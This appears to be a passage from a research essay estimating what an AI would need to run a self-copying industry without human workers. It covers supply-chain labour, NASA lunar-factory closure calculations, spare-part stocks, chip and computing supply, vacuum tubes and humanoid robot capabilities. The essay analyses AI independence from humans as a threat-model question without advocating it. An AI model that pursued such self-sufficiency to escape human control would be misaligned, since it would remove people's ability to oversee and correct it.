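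The count is too high in other ways. It leaves out the 1.8 million people who make food but includes the truckers who deliver it. It also includes chemical workers who make medicines and soap, machinery workers who make tractors, and utility workers who supply homes with water and gas. Many of the employees counted work in sales or accounts, which an AI could do without a robot or would not need at all.

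Above all, these industries supply a whole country, while AI uses only a small part of what they make. Deloitte's *global semiconductor talent shortage* estimates that the chip industry directly employs more than two million people worldwide. Balkan Green Energy News' *IEA, Employment in the energy sector is growing twice as fast* reports 22.6 million workers worldwide in electricity generation, grids and storage. The total of about 25 million is consistent with Cotra's and Lee's tens of millions, but if AI used 2% of the world's electricity, its proportional share of the electricity workers would be only about 450,000.

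The International Energy Agency estimates that 76 million people worked in energy in 2024, but this total is a poor measure of what AI needs because it includes people who make vehicles or work on energy efficiency. The agency's breakdown by type of work is more useful. More than half of energy workers have applied technical jobs, such as electrician, pipefitter or power-line worker, compared with a quarter of workers in the wider economy. The agency finds that current uses of AI do little to reduce the need for these technical workers, because most of their work is manual.

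The American count is also too low because it excludes the workers abroad who make many of the country's chips and much of its machinery. The figures leave out self-employed truckers and put workers at city-owned utilities under local government. Even the second group omits industrial repair shops, warehouses and engineering firms.

The suppliers' own suppliers are the hardest part to estimate. A chip plant needs pumps, the pump maker needs bearings, and the bearing maker needs grinding machines. In the table, the second group adds more people than the first contained, so the count shows no sign of leveling off after one round. It must level off somewhere, but these employment figures cannot show where, because they do not separate workers who make bearings for chip-plant pumps from those who make bearings for washing machines.

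A smaller AI population would need less of everything, but the reductions would be uneven. Halving the demand for power could halve the number of power plants and their crews, but halving the demand for chips would not halve the number of different kinds of machine in a chip plant. Each kind would still need its own materials and spare parts.

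## Materials and parts: the cost of the last few percent

Employment figures cannot show where the chain of suppliers ends. Engineers who design self-copying factories instead start with raw material and add only the machines they need to turn it into more of the same machines. The NASA team took this approach, using numbers for chemical elements but much looser arguments for parts.

### Tons of soil for a ton of machine

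For elements, the team used the extraction ratio, the number of tons of raw material a factory must process to get enough of one element for a ton of finished machine. It adapted the measure from Freitas's *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (1980). *Feasibility* gives the formula as

*R* = *O* / (*E* × *I*),

where *O* is the element's share of the finished machine, *I* is its share of the raw material, and *E* is the fraction of it that the plant manages to extract.

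Take a machine that is 89% iron, 10% aluminum and 1% copper. Soil from the Moon's dark plains contains 13.2% iron, 6.8% aluminum and only 14.4 parts per million of copper, and the team assumed that a plant could extract 93% of any element. The ratios are then:

- iron: 0.89 / (0.93 × 0.132) ≈ 7.3
- aluminum: 0.10 / (0.93 × 0.068) ≈ 1.6
- copper: 0.01 / (0.93 × 0.0000144) ≈ 750

If the factory extracts all three metals from the same soil, the highest ratio determines how much it has to dig. The first 7.3 tons supply all the iron and aluminum, which make up 99% of the machine. The factory has to process about 100 times as much soil to get the last 1%.

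The team calculated the ratio for three possible compositions of a self-copying factory. The first is based on the materials that American manufacturing consumed from 1972 to 1976. Freitas and Merkle explain that Freitas had adjusted these figures for a space probe, for example to allow for the silver in coins and the carbon black in tires. The second, called "demandite", is a simpler average of American consumption in 1968. The third is the team's own estimate for its lunar factory.

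| Composition | Elements | Ratio for full closure | Soil for one 100-ton copy (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| American manufacturing | 84 | 2,984 | 298,400 |
| Demandite | 28 | 1,631 | 163,100 |
| NASA's lunar factory | 18 | 45 | 4,500 |

All three pass 90% closure at ratios between 2 and 14. The team estimates that the remaining 10% takes 10 to 1,000 times as much soil. Freitas and Zachary put the upper figure at 10,000 times in a draft of their conference paper, but this is inconsistent with the draft's own numbers, since 2,984 is only about 1,500 times 2.

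The team concluded that a lunar factory might do better to import the last 5 to 10% from Earth. A factory without imports must instead use elements common in its soil. The 18-element design therefore leaves out copper, nickel, zinc, tin and tungsten. At a ratio of 45, the soil would yield only about 60 kilograms of copper for the whole 100-ton factory, so the design uses aluminum wire, which has to be thicker to carry the same current. Ellery's short list of materials follows the same logic.

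The ratio of 45 is probably too low. The team applied the 93% efficiency to every element "for simplicity", but a plant that recovers 93% of the aluminum may recover much less of an element present in parts per million. If it recovered only half of the scarcest element, the ratio would rise to 84.

The factory's design also used a slightly lower ratio of 40, which *LMF Chemical Processing Sector* explains as a compromise. Below 10, the soil yields too little hydrogen, carbon, boron and chlorine for full closure. Earlier lunar designs, with ratios of 1.1 to 1.7, extracted only about six elements and could not be expected to exceed 60 to 90% closure. Above 100, the plant would struggle to process soil fast enough to copy itself in a year.

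At a ratio of 40, hydrogen is the element most likely to run out. The factory's 4,000 tons of soil contain about 200 kilograms of it, and the factory needs 190 for its water, acids, ammonia and other chemicals. That leaves 5% for leaks and spills. Nearly 40% of the hydrogen is in the water, and most of the water goes into plaster for the casting molds. A serious leak could stop the factory from copying itself, even with plenty of metal left.

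### Rich ores, far apart

The same machine needs much less ore on Earth. With ore that is 0.5% copper, the copper ratio for the example machine falls from 750 to about 2. If the iron ore is 30% iron and the aluminum ore is 25% aluminum, each ton of machine also needs 3.2 tons of iron ore and 0.4 tons of aluminum ore. The ores come from different mines, so the ratios add up, to a total of 5.8 tons of ore for each ton of machine. A 100-ton factory that copied itself once a year would use less than two tons of ore a day.

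On Earth, water supplies plenty of hydrogen, air supplies nitrogen and oxygen, plants and coal supply carbon, and salt supplies sodium and chlorine. Several of these elements are among the hardest to get on the Moon.

Supplying a factory on Earth is difficult because the raw materials can be far apart. A lunar factory can get all 18 elements from the pit around it, while one on Earth may need a separate mine for each metal. For example, according to *Ford Rouge Factory Tour* (2025), a history by The Henry Ford museum in Dearborn, Ford owned forests, iron mines and limestone quarries in Michigan, Minnesota and Wisconsin. It also mined coal in Kentucky, West Virginia and Pennsylvania, and ran a rubber plantation in Brazil. It operated a fleet of ore freighters and a regional railroad to move these materials.

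An industry that needed two tons of ore a day could use a few trucks instead of freighters. But each mine would still need digging machines, power and a usable road, and the industry would have to make and repair all of them. The extraction ratio measures only the tons processed, so it leaves out most of what it takes to add an element on Earth.

A factory could avoid the transport by using local dirt for everything, as Lackner and Wendt proposed for their desert robots, but the ratio would then be closer to the lunar one. Ordinary rock contains roughly 60 parts per million of copper, so the example machine would need about 180 tons of rock. Copper wire salvaged from an abandoned building is nearly pure, and 11 kilograms of it would supply a ton of machines. Robots could put off opening a copper mine while the scrap lasted.

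Material needs alone are a weak reason to think a robot industry on Earth must be large. Supplying a few dozen elements might require a few dozen mines and plants, most of which could be small.

### Why a finite list can still be long

Parts are harder to assess because there are no data on them comparable to a table of soil samples. The NASA team relied on two general arguments that the list of parts must be finite.

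The first condition is that making each part requires, on average, less than one new part. Nobody has measured this average for a real factory, and an average taken from the first list could be badly misleading. Suppose a factory has 1,000 kinds of part, and its existing machines can make 990 of them, such as bolts and brackets. The other ten each need special equipment with 20 new kinds of part, or 200 in all. The average is only 0.2, so the formula predicts that the list will end at 1,250 kinds.

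But the 200 new parts belong to special equipment, and they may be much harder to make than bolts. If each requires another 1.5 new parts, the next rounds add 300, then 450, then 675. The average has to stay below one in later rounds too, even as the parts become more unusual. The list would eventually end, since the world's industry uses a finite number of parts, but by then the factory might include most of that industry.

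The second argument, which *Feasibility* takes from von Tiesenhausen and Darbro, is that a finite number of operations and machines is enough to make the parts of every existing machine. If all those machines were taken apart, the number of parts would be finite. The same reasoning applies to materials, because one process can yield more than one, as when a plant splits sand into silicon and oxygen.

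This proves very little about how small the industry could be, because it starts with every machine in the world and shows only that the full set is enough to reproduce itself.

The claim that a few machines can make many kinds of parts is more useful, and some evidence supports it. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector* describes a production line at the Ingersoll-Rand Company in the 1970s, where six computer-controlled machine tools could make about 500 different parts, mainly for hoists and winches. Three operators and a supervisor ran the line on each shift. Matching its output by manual methods would have taken about 30 machines and 30 operators.

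However, the six machines had about 500 cutting tools, as many as there were kinds of part. Cutting tools wear out, and the line made hoists, so it had to get new cutters and machine tools from elsewhere. A plan in a Japanese government study from the same period came closer to self-copying. It was for a factory where a crew of ten would make some 2,000 kinds of part and assemble them into gearboxes, spindle heads and other machine components. The study's stated goals included self-reproduction.

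The NASA factory was supposed to need only about 1,000 kinds of part, which looks low compared with the Model T. That simple car had 5,000 parts according to Yarnell's *Hand-to-Mouth Inventory and the Model T*, and more than 10,000 according to The Henry Ford (2020). Many of those were duplicates, but the NASA factory had to include a chemical plant, lasers, robots and solar cells.

The team got its figure by assuming that each kind of part appears 1,000 times among the factory's million parts. If each appeared only 100 times, there would be 10,000 kinds, and the casting robot's library of patterns would weigh a ton instead of 100 kilograms. A ton is still manageable. The greater risk is that the factory's four processes could not make some of the extra 9,000 kinds.

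### Closing the gaps one at a time

The only way to find out how large a closed factory has to be is to design one in detail. Under the team's procedure, each machine the designer adds to fill a gap needs its own parts and materials, so the designer has to check the whole list again.

Freitas and Merkle compare this to writing a sentence that correctly counts its own letters. Changing "six" to "seven" may fix one count, but it adds two e's, a v and an n, so the writer has to correct those counts too.

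The team applied the first check, whether the factory can make each item at all, to the factory's chemicals. Boron shows how needing a little of one chemical can create a need for several others. The factory uses at most a few kilograms of boron a year, to give the silicon in its chips and solar cells the right electrical properties. To extract it, the factory may have to treat the ore with sodium carbonate, and then needs sulfuric acid and magnesium. Purifying the boron takes chlorine, hydrogen and a hot filament, and recovering the sodium and sulfur for reuse takes calcium chloride.

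Manufacturers have usually made sulfuric acid with a catalyst of platinum or vanadium, which are scarce on the Moon, so the team substituted iron oxide or powdered ceramic. The plant would make nitric acid without platinum by passing air through an electric spark, but this converts at most 2.5% of the gas. The team did not work out what to make the boron filament from, but guessed that it would weigh less than a kilogram.

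The list did close, growing from 12 elements for metals, ceramics, electronics and magnets to 18 elements and 11 other chemicals. If the formula for the growth of a parts list applied here, going from 12 items to 29 would mean that each item required about 0.6 new ones on average. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about parts, because chemical processes can often recover what they use, and because there are fewer than a hundred elements to choose from but no such limit on the number of possible parts.

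The team only roughly checked whether the factory could produce enough material fast enough. The acid plant weighs 2.5 tons and can produce about 91 tons of material a year. That would be enough for a 100-ton factory if at least 9 tons of the factory were made of something that doesn't go through the plant, such as cast basalt. Otherwise, the plant would have to be larger and hold more acid, which would require more hydrogen, already the scarcest supply. The team's options for dealing with a hydrogen shortage were to use less, process more soil, find richer soil, copy the factory more slowly, or import some hydrogen.

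In *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, Marinko (2026) draws on a career in industrial process engineering to argue that people who discuss self-copying machines skip the hardest part. For example, a furnace needs a heat-resistant lining, which itself has to be made in a furnace. Marinko knows of no study that has worked through this loop with an actual process flowsheet.

The NASA team drew a flowsheet for its acid plant, with 34 pieces of equipment and 111 connections that each need at least one valve. It only suggested materials for furnace linings. One was a cement based on aluminum oxide that can withstand about 1,800 °C, and the team expected such cements to set at about 1,100 °C. A furnace that reaches only that lower temperature could therefore bake the lining for a hotter one, which would partly solve the problem of making linings.

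Marinko's other example is electrical wire insulation, which is nearly all plastic and depends on a petrochemical industry. The NASA factory would wrap its wire in basalt fiber. Marinko objects that mineral insulation is brittle and heavy, and that applying it to fine wire takes entirely different equipment. A commenter replied that a glassy coating would be enough at low voltages, especially with more space between the wires. That might work for power cables, but a good motor needs many turns of thin wire packed closely, which Ellery's group could not achieve with its printed coils.

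On Earth, a robot industry could make ordinary plastic insulation using carbon from oil or vegetation if it added another chemical plant. It would need pumps, vessels and controls for that plant, and the designer would have to repeat the checks.

### Whether the River Rouge made its own machines

Ford's River Rouge complex was less self-sufficient than its reputation suggests, even for making cars. According to the museum's history, it eventually produced virtually every component of the Model T, but Ford never had fewer than 6,000 suppliers serving the plant.

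Yarnell reports that historians have overstated Ford's self-sufficiency. Until 1916, outside firms made about half of the parts in each Model T, which shows that a company can look self-contained while depending heavily on others. Ford was still building its cars at the older Highland Park plant then, so the figure does not show how much the Rouge bought later.

Making every material and part for its cars would not have been enough for the Rouge to copy itself, because the copy would also need machine tools. Weber (2003), in *The Rouge an Industrial Icon*, reports that the plant had 53,000. If each lasted 20 years, Ford would have needed about 2,650 new ones a year, or 50 a week, just to replace those that wore out.

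Ford probably made some of its own tooling, since Weber lists a tool and die plant at the Rouge. But such plants mostly make the molds, cutters and fixtures that go into machine tools. According to Assembly Magazine's *Automation Pioneers*, Ford had installed 15,000 machine tools by 1914 and had 45,000 in 1927, an average increase of about 2,300 a year. Neither Weber nor the museum mentions a works at the Rouge that built machine tools at that rate.

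Ford also worked with specialist builders. In 1912 Highland Park received a 21-foot-long milling machine from the Ingersoll company that could cut 15 engine blocks in one batch. According to The Henry Ford, teams of Ford specialists developed such machines with machine-tool designers. Ford probably still bought many of its machine tools after it moved production to the Rouge, though none of these accounts gives the share.

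The Rouge is therefore weak evidence that a single site can reach full closure. It made steel from ore, while the Sprout-Waldron machine shop in Pennsylvania bought its metal, but the shop was probably closer to being able to copy its own lathes. A self-supplying industry would have to make both its own metal and its own machine tools.

The Rouge's size is also a poor guide to how large such an industry must be. At its peak, the plant employed more than 100,000 people and made 4,000 cars a day. A plant that made four cars a day would need almost as many kinds of machines, but far fewer of each.

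### How far a stock of vitamin parts goes

A system that cannot make everything can still grow for as long as its vitamin parts last. If it makes a fraction *c* of each new machine by weight, a stock of *S* tons supports

*S* / (1 − *c*)

tons of new machines. At 96% closure, 4 tons of vitamin parts are enough for 100 tons of machines. A thousand copies of a 100-ton factory would need 4,000 tons.

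| Closure by weight | Vitamin parts per 100-ton copy (tons) | Stock for 1,000 copies (tons) | Copies from a 4,000-ton stock | Doublings, starting from one factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 10,000 | 400 | 8.6 |
| 96% | 4 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 10.0 |
| 99% | 1 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 12.0 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 100 | 40,000 | 15.3 |

If the factories doubled in number every year, raising closure from 90% to 99.9% would allow less than seven more years of growth. Doubling the stock of vitamin parts would add one year. Maintaining a single factory would use far fewer of these parts than growth does. A factory that replaced a tenth of its machines each year would need 0.4 tons of vitamin parts annually. At that rate, 4,000 tons would be enough for 10,000 years, although the parts would not last that long in storage.

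4,000 tons is not much for robots salvaging what people left behind. If each abandoned car yielded 50 kilograms of usable motors, bearings and electronics, 80,000 cars would supply that weight. But the salvage also has to include the right parts. If it contained enough vacuum-pump seals for only 300 factories, growth would stop at 300, however many car motors remained.

The commonly cited range of 90 to 96% closure is weak evidence for a factory that copies itself. The NASA factory was meant to reach full closure in materials and parts, although Marinko treats the range as an assumption of that study. The range comes from earlier studies of space factories that made other products, such as solar cells. A factory that also has to copy its own production machinery needs more kinds of parts and might fall well short of 96%.

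Measuring by weight also understates the remaining gap. As Marinko points out, the missing few percent are the hardest items to make, including precision bearings, sensors and chips, which are the main vitamin part. A factory that can make everything except bearings still cannot make a working robot if every robot needs them.

The equipment to make these items may weigh far more than the items themselves. Suppose a 100-ton factory needs one ton of bearings for each copy, and a plant to make them weighs 200 tons. Adding the plant to the first factory would triple its weight, while a 200-ton stock of bearings would weigh the same as the plant and be enough for 200 copies. Once those copies were built, the factories would weigh about 20,000 tons, and a bearing plant would add only 1%. With a large enough stock, it would make sense to grow first and build the bearing plant later, provided the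 factories could make the plant's parts before the bearings ran out.

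## Chips and computers for the machines and the AI

Designers of self-copying factories have been more willing to import chips than any other part. George Friedman, an engineer quoted by Freitas and Merkle, argued that designers should compare the weight of each machine with the weight of what it makes. A chip plant has many tons of equipment but produces only a few ounces of chips, so it is a poor choice to copy early on.

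### Tons of equipment for ounces of chips

Freitas and Merkle put this ratio at about 35,000, or roughly a ton of equipment for every ounce of chips. They calculate that the equipment would take 24 days to make its own weight in chips at one chip a minute, which assumes that each chip weighs at least an ounce. The bare silicon in even a very large chip weighs about 1.5 grams, so a one-ton machine would need about 15 months at the same rate. Freitas and Merkle expect a ratio of only about 50 for a machine that builds with individual atoms, but nobody has built such a machine.

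The ratio is a good reason to import the first chips, but it is a poor guide to how much chip-making a factory needs, because a factory never has to make its own weight in chips. In 24 days the same equipment would make 35,000 chips, probably more than a 100-ton factory contains. However, the equipment doesn't shrink in proportion to demand. The smallest plant that works may be one that could supply hundreds of factories, and the first factory would have to include the whole plant.

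Nobody knows how small a chip plant could be. The NASA team allowed 3 to 7 tons for making the chips of 1980. A single machine that the Dutch company ASML makes to print the circuit patterns of today's most advanced chips weighs about 150 tons, more than the whole NASA factory.

### Computing for a factory and computing for an AI

The NASA factory would have needed very little computing by current standards. Freitas and Zachary estimated that it would take about 16 gigabits to operate the factory and 272 gigabits (34 gigabytes) to describe it, and thought both figures were probably too high. NVIDIA's Rubin AI chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the description eight times over.

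An AI like today's best models needs far more computing capacity than the NASA factory. NVIDIA sells Rubin chips in a rack called the Vera Rubin NVL72, which combines 72 of them with 36 ordinary processors. The rack has up to 75 terabytes of memory, about 2,200 times what the NASA factory needed. It weighs about 4,000 pounds (1.8 tons), according to Hashrate Index, a data site for the computing industry. The rack is slightly lighter than the NASA factory's central computer but draws at least five times as much power.

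The factory's entire 1.7 megawatts would run only five to nine racks of NVIDIA's Rubin chips, with no power left for the furnaces and robots. NVIDIA's specifications put 40,000 Rubin chips in a 100-megawatt data center, which works out to 180 kilowatts per 72-chip rack, so the factory could run nine racks. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* allows 227 kilowatts per rack, which would limit the factory to seven. Supermicro also sets aside 5 megawatts for every 16 racks, and at that rate the factory could run five.

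A few racks can still run many AIs. The testing company Artificial Analysis measures this by replaying recorded work by coding agents (AI models that write and test software) and counting how many agents a system can serve at once without falling below a set speed. NVIDIA reports that on this test, its GB300 rack, the generation before Vera Rubin, served 61,400 agents per megawatt, or 57.5 per chip, running the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. At that rate, 1.7 megawatts would support about 104,000 agents.

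The true number is probably lower, because the result implies less than 1 kilowatt per chip. NVIDIA's data-center figure for the newer Rubin chip is 2.5 kilowatts, which includes more of the supporting equipment. With that much power for each GB300 chip, the factory could support about 39,000 agents, still far more than it could use. The slower version of the lunar industry modeled by Metzger and colleagues has 60 robots. Even if each robot had its own AI, one GB300 rack could serve nearly 70 times that many.

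A small base could therefore manage with less than a rack. A model of this size has to be spread over several chips, so a server with eight is a more realistic minimum than a single chip. Such a server would run about 11 agents with NVIDIA's older H200 chips, which served 1.4 agents each in the same test. NVIDIA lists the DGX B300, a server with eight newer chips, at 168 kilograms, which is less than 0.2% of the weight of the NASA factory.

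Robots also need their own computers. In the coding test, an agent has up to 3 to 10 seconds to begin its answer, depending on the speed target. A robot that is slipping or dropping a part has to react much sooner, so it would need fast control on board and could leave only the planning to the server. NVIDIA's Jetson Thor, a computer sold for humanoid robots, has 128 gigabytes of memory and draws at most 130 watts, so sixty of them would draw at most about 8 kilowatts. The coding results are only a rough guide to how much server time each robot would need, because writing software is very different from repairing a pump.

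As long as the chips come from outside, adding the AI enlarges the base only modestly. One Vera Rubin rack at 227 kilowatts would need about 3 tons of extra solar canopy, based on the NASA team's ratio of weight to power. Together, the rack and its panels would add about 5 tons. On Earth, running the rack through a 12-hour night would take about 14 more tons of batteries at 200 watt-hours per kilogram, plus panels to charge them. Pausing the AI overnight would avoid the need for these extra batteries and panels.

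### Living off the existing stock

The easiest way to postpone chip-making is to use chips that people have already made. *AI Chip Sales*, by the research group Epoch AI, measures the supply in "H100-equivalents", so a chip that does 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as NVIDIA's H100 counts as 2.3. Epoch's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with about 16 million of them in operation. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives a similar total of 17.1 million. Epoch's *Data Insights* puts growth in computing capacity at 2.6 times in a year. If that pace held through 2026, the total sold would be about 50 million by the end of the year.

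How many AIs or robots this could serve depends on how much hardware each one uses:

| Computing for each AI or robot | Number that 50 million H100-equivalents could serve |
|---|---|
| A share of a GB300 rack, at 57.5 agents per chip | about 1.2 billion |
| A share of an H200 server, at 1.4 agents per chip | 70 million |
| Eight H100s of its own | about 6 million |
| A whole Vera Rubin rack of its own | about 78,000 |

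The first row counts each GB300 chip as 2.5 H100s and assumes that the whole stock is equally efficient. The stock actually mixes old and new chips, so the total for a model like DeepSeek's probably lies between the first two rows. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, reach a similar range by starting from the memory that manufacturers are expected to ship from 2025 through 2027. They conclude that the resulting chips, some of which don't exist yet, could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones.

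Even in the last row, the stock would equip 78,000 factories of 100 tons each, or 7.8 million tons in total, if every factory had a Vera Rubin rack's worth of computing. A single factory would have to double 16 times to reach that number. At one doubling a year, this would take longer than the three to six years Epoch AI considers a typical chip's lifespan, so the chips might wear out before the factories ran short of them.

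Using inherited chips involves no loss of speed, and a base could keep nine spare racks, weighing about 16 tons in total. But Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York State, so a small industry would have to leave most of the inherited chips switched off.

The robots' motors, sensors and batteries also depend on small control chips, which Epoch doesn't count. Cars and appliances contain plenty of these, but robots would have to find the right ones and adapt them to new machines. Another advantage of salvaging whole circuit boards is that a board already connects each chip to the parts it needs.

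### Making older chips

Once the stock ran out, copying the latest chips would be the hardest way to replace it. NVIDIA counts more than 350 factory sites in 30 countries in the supply chain for its Vera Rubin racks. Many of those sites probably do the same work to meet demand, so a small industry wouldn't need 350 different plants. But each rack contains 1,296 NVIDIA and memory chips, plus cooling equipment, power supplies and circuit boards, and a closed base would have to make every kind of part.

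Older chips have larger features, so they can be made with less precise equipment. They would easily be good enough for the NASA factory. Around 2000, a common memory chip held 256 megabits, so about 1,060 of them would store the factory's full description.

Chips like those made in 2000 would be a poor way to run a large AI model. Intel's Pentium 4, a leading processor that year, had 42 million transistors, the tiny switches that do a chip's computing, and drew about 55 watts. Nvidia's H200 has 80 billion transistors and draws 700 watts. Ignoring modest differences in clock speed, matching one H200 by transistor count would take about 1,900 Pentium 4s, which would draw about 105 kilowatts. Matching its memory would take another 4,400 memory chips.

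Replacing an eight-chip server, enough for about 11 agents, would therefore take about 50,000 old chips. These processors alone would draw 840 kilowatts, half the NASA factory's power. The machine would also run more slowly than the comparison suggests, because signals would travel between thousands of separate chips. At Freitas and Merkle's rate of one chip a minute, making the chips would take about five weeks, so power is a bigger obstacle than the number of chips.

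If the AI could run more slowly, it would need fewer processors. It would still need nearly all the memory, about 35,000 of the 50,000 chips, because the model has to be stored at any speed. A smaller model would reduce both. If a model one-tenth the size were good enough to run the industry, the computer would need only about 5,000 chips and 84 kilowatts, which a 100-ton factory could plausibly supply.

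Even with these savings, the industry would need a chip plant, because older chips still require very pure silicon, furnaces, vacuum pumps, and chemicals for adding and removing thin layers. The NASA team's allowance of 3 to 7 tons is the only weight proposed for such a plant in a small self-copying factory, and the team did not show that the plant could make its own equipment.

### Drawing circuits with an electron beam

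Modern plants print a pattern across a chip in a fraction of a second by shining light through a mask. The electron beam that Byrnes suggested would trace the pattern bit by bit instead. The time to draw one layer is

*t* = *f* × *D* × *A* / *I*,

where *A* is the area of silicon, *f* is the fraction of it that the beam has to expose, *D* is the electric charge needed per unit of area, and *I* is the beam current.

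An H200 and its memory contain roughly 60 square centimeters of silicon. Suppose the electron beam has to expose half of that, the coating on the silicon needs 100 microcoulombs per square centimeter, and the current is 1 nanoampere, a plausible value for fine patterns. Each layer then takes 35 days. With 50 layers, one machine would need almost five years to draw an H200 with its memory.

This would be hopeless for a company but might be enough for a small base. Eight machines could replace an eight-chip server about every five years and keep 11 agents running. If each drew 10 kilowatts, they would use 80 kilowatts in total, about 5% of the NASA factory's power.

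The estimate is optimistic because it assumes every chip works. A speck of dust or a brief power failure could ruin years of drawing, and if half the chips failed, the base would need 16 machines. A stronger beam would speed up the work but blur the pattern, because electrons repel one another. Drawing many small chips and joining the good ones would limit the loss from each mistake.

The electron beam replaces only the step that sets the pattern. The base would not need ASML's 150-ton machine, but the silicon would still have to go through the furnaces and chemical baths dozens of times, to the same precision. A slow electron-beam plant might therefore need only a few machines of each kind, but nearly as many kinds as a modern plant.

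### Vacuum tubes

Ellery goes further and gives up chips altogether. Ellery also rules out printed plastic electronics, because they are unstable and their ingredients are hard to make from lunar materials. That leaves the vacuum tube, a glass or ceramic container in which heated metal gives off electrons. Early computers used tubes as switches. Colossus, the British codebreaking machine of the Second World War, had 2,400 of them.

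Tubes suit a self-copying factory because they have several uses, and each new use adds few new kinds of parts. Ellery's metal printer melts its material with an electron gun, which is a type of tube. Other tubes can detect light or turn the heat of a solar furnace into electricity. Tubes can also last a long time. A British Broadcasting Corporation transmitter tube ran for 232,592 hours between 1935 and 1961.

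They do need nickel and tungsten, both of which the NASA team left out of its 18-element factory. Ellery would look for nickel on the Moon in the remains of metallic asteroids. On Earth, robots could get both metals from scrap.

To save parts, Ellery would build small special-purpose circuits instead of a general computer. They consist of artificial neurons, each of which computes

*y* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ).

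The neuron multiplies each input *x* by a fixed weight *w*, adds the results, and passes the sum through a function *f* that limits the output. A magnetic memory stores the designs, and a 3D printer makes a new circuit whenever the factory needs a different program. Ellery tested the idea with a circuit of just two neurons, which steered a small desktop robot around obstacles. But Ellery had not yet printed such a circuit, so the test supports the design but doesn't show whether a factory could make it.

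This kind of circuit could run motors and simple vehicles, but not anything like a modern AI. If each tube took 1 watt to heat, the NASA factory's entire power supply would heat 1.7 million tubes, about 4% of the number of transistors in a Pentium 4. Replacing every transistor in one H200 with these tubes would take 80 gigawatts, comparable to the power that all the world's AI computing draws. Ellery thinks engineers could plausibly make tubes much smaller, but nobody has shown that they could shrink them enough to close this gap.

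Memory would be just as hard. Ellery's magnetic memory stores each bit in a small ring of magnetic material. If a ring weighed 1 milligram, storing the 272 gigabits that describe the NASA factory would take 272 tons of rings, nearly three times the weight of the factory. Even the 16 gigabits needed to operate the factory would take 16 tons.

Tubes would be more useful alongside salvaged chips. If tube circuits controlled the pumps, furnaces and simpler vehicles, the base could save its chips for the AI and the robots that do delicate work. The stock of chips would then support more growth and give the AI more time to learn to make new ones. If the AI never learned, the simple machines might keep running after the last chip failed, but there would be no AI to direct them or work out how to fix unfamiliar faults.

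## How much human work robots can take over

Fixing an unfamiliar fault takes manual work as well as intelligence. In most factories people do this work, even where machines do nearly all of the production. An AI without people would need robots for every essential task, including the rare and awkward ones, so automating nearly all of the work would not be enough.

### Humanoid robots in 2026

Robots that do one job in one place are common. Factories worldwide now use 5 million robots (The Robot Report, 2026). Most repeat fixed motions, and people handle anything that varies. Companies are developing humanoid robots to do the varied work, but so far there are far fewer of them.

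Makers shipped more than 13,000 humanoids in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). The market research firm Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026, almost four times as many as a year earlier. It counted more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). The head of a Chinese industry body said that China alone shipped more than 40,000 in the first half of the year, according to *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026). That figure and Counterpoint's probably use different definitions of a humanoid.

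By either count, few of these robots do industrial work. Counterpoint Research found that 13% of the robots shipped in the first half went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics, together about 4,000 robots. More than 60% went to entertainment, research and collecting training data. Parks, shops and other public places accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter. In June, BMW was still testing humanoids at two of its plants, according to eWeek's *BMW’s Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI* (2026).

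The robots are already fairly cheap. AgiBot, the largest maker, took in almost $300 million and shipped 9,700 humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). That is about $31,000 per robot, though the average price may be lower because AgiBot also sells services. Many of the robots are small models built for shows and classrooms, so a machine strong enough for factory work could cost much more.

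Good data on breakdowns are scarce. The American company Figure kept one of its humanoids walking on a treadmill for nine days, or 216 hours, in a test meant to run until the robot failed. It covered 348 miles, according to a statement by the company's chief executive reported in Le Fil Robotique's *Un robot humanoïde parcourt 1,2 million de pas lors d'un test d'endurance* (2026). This is encouraging for the legs, but the test involved only one robot, which walked on a flat surface, drew power from a cable and did no work with its hands. In the Asterisk debate, Lee compares robots with the human body, which can work for 10 to 30 years in a wide range of situations and heals many of its own injuries, whereas humanoids rely on people to repair them.

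### Success on manual tasks

The best recent evidence on what robots can do comes from Apple. In *On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues (2026) connected a general AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, to a robot arm with a two-fingered gripper and three cameras. The model looks at the scene, writes code to move the arm, checks the result and tries again. It had not trained or practiced on the twelve test tasks, which included nesting cups by size, pouring blocks onto a plate and putting away every tool except the hammer.

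Opus succeeded in 104 of 108 trials. Two leading models built specifically to control robots succeeded in 49 and 30 on the same arm. The comparison slightly favors Opus because it could restart the arm after a safety stop, while a stop ended the other models' trials. Without restarts, Opus still succeeded 94 times.

The model also found its own ways around obstacles. When a bottle stood out of reach, it used a wooden spoon to tip the bottle closer. When a bowl was too wide to grip, it slid the plate up to the bowl and pushed the bowl onto the plate.

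These results support Cotra's view that software limits robots more than their bodies do. With the same simulated robot, replacing Opus 4.5 with Opus 5.5 raised the success rate on 120 simulated tasks from 35% to 83%.

However, the arm is slow. A successful trial took 280 seconds on average, and the arm was idle for 211 of them while the model reasoned. Bagherieh and colleagues concede that this is not yet practical, but they expect the arm to get faster as AI becomes cheaper.

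A robot working around the clock at that speed would attempt about 309 tasks a day and fail at 11 of them. According to *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy*, by the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, replacing a human worker often requires about 99.99% accuracy. At that accuracy, the same robot would fail about once every 32 days.

Success rates are lower on harder tasks. Without practice, Opus 5.5 succeeded 26% of the time on 42 simulated tasks that need two arms. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) cites a similar result for GPT-6 Astra, which reached 22.5% on the same benchmark and almost never succeeded on tasks that needed precision.

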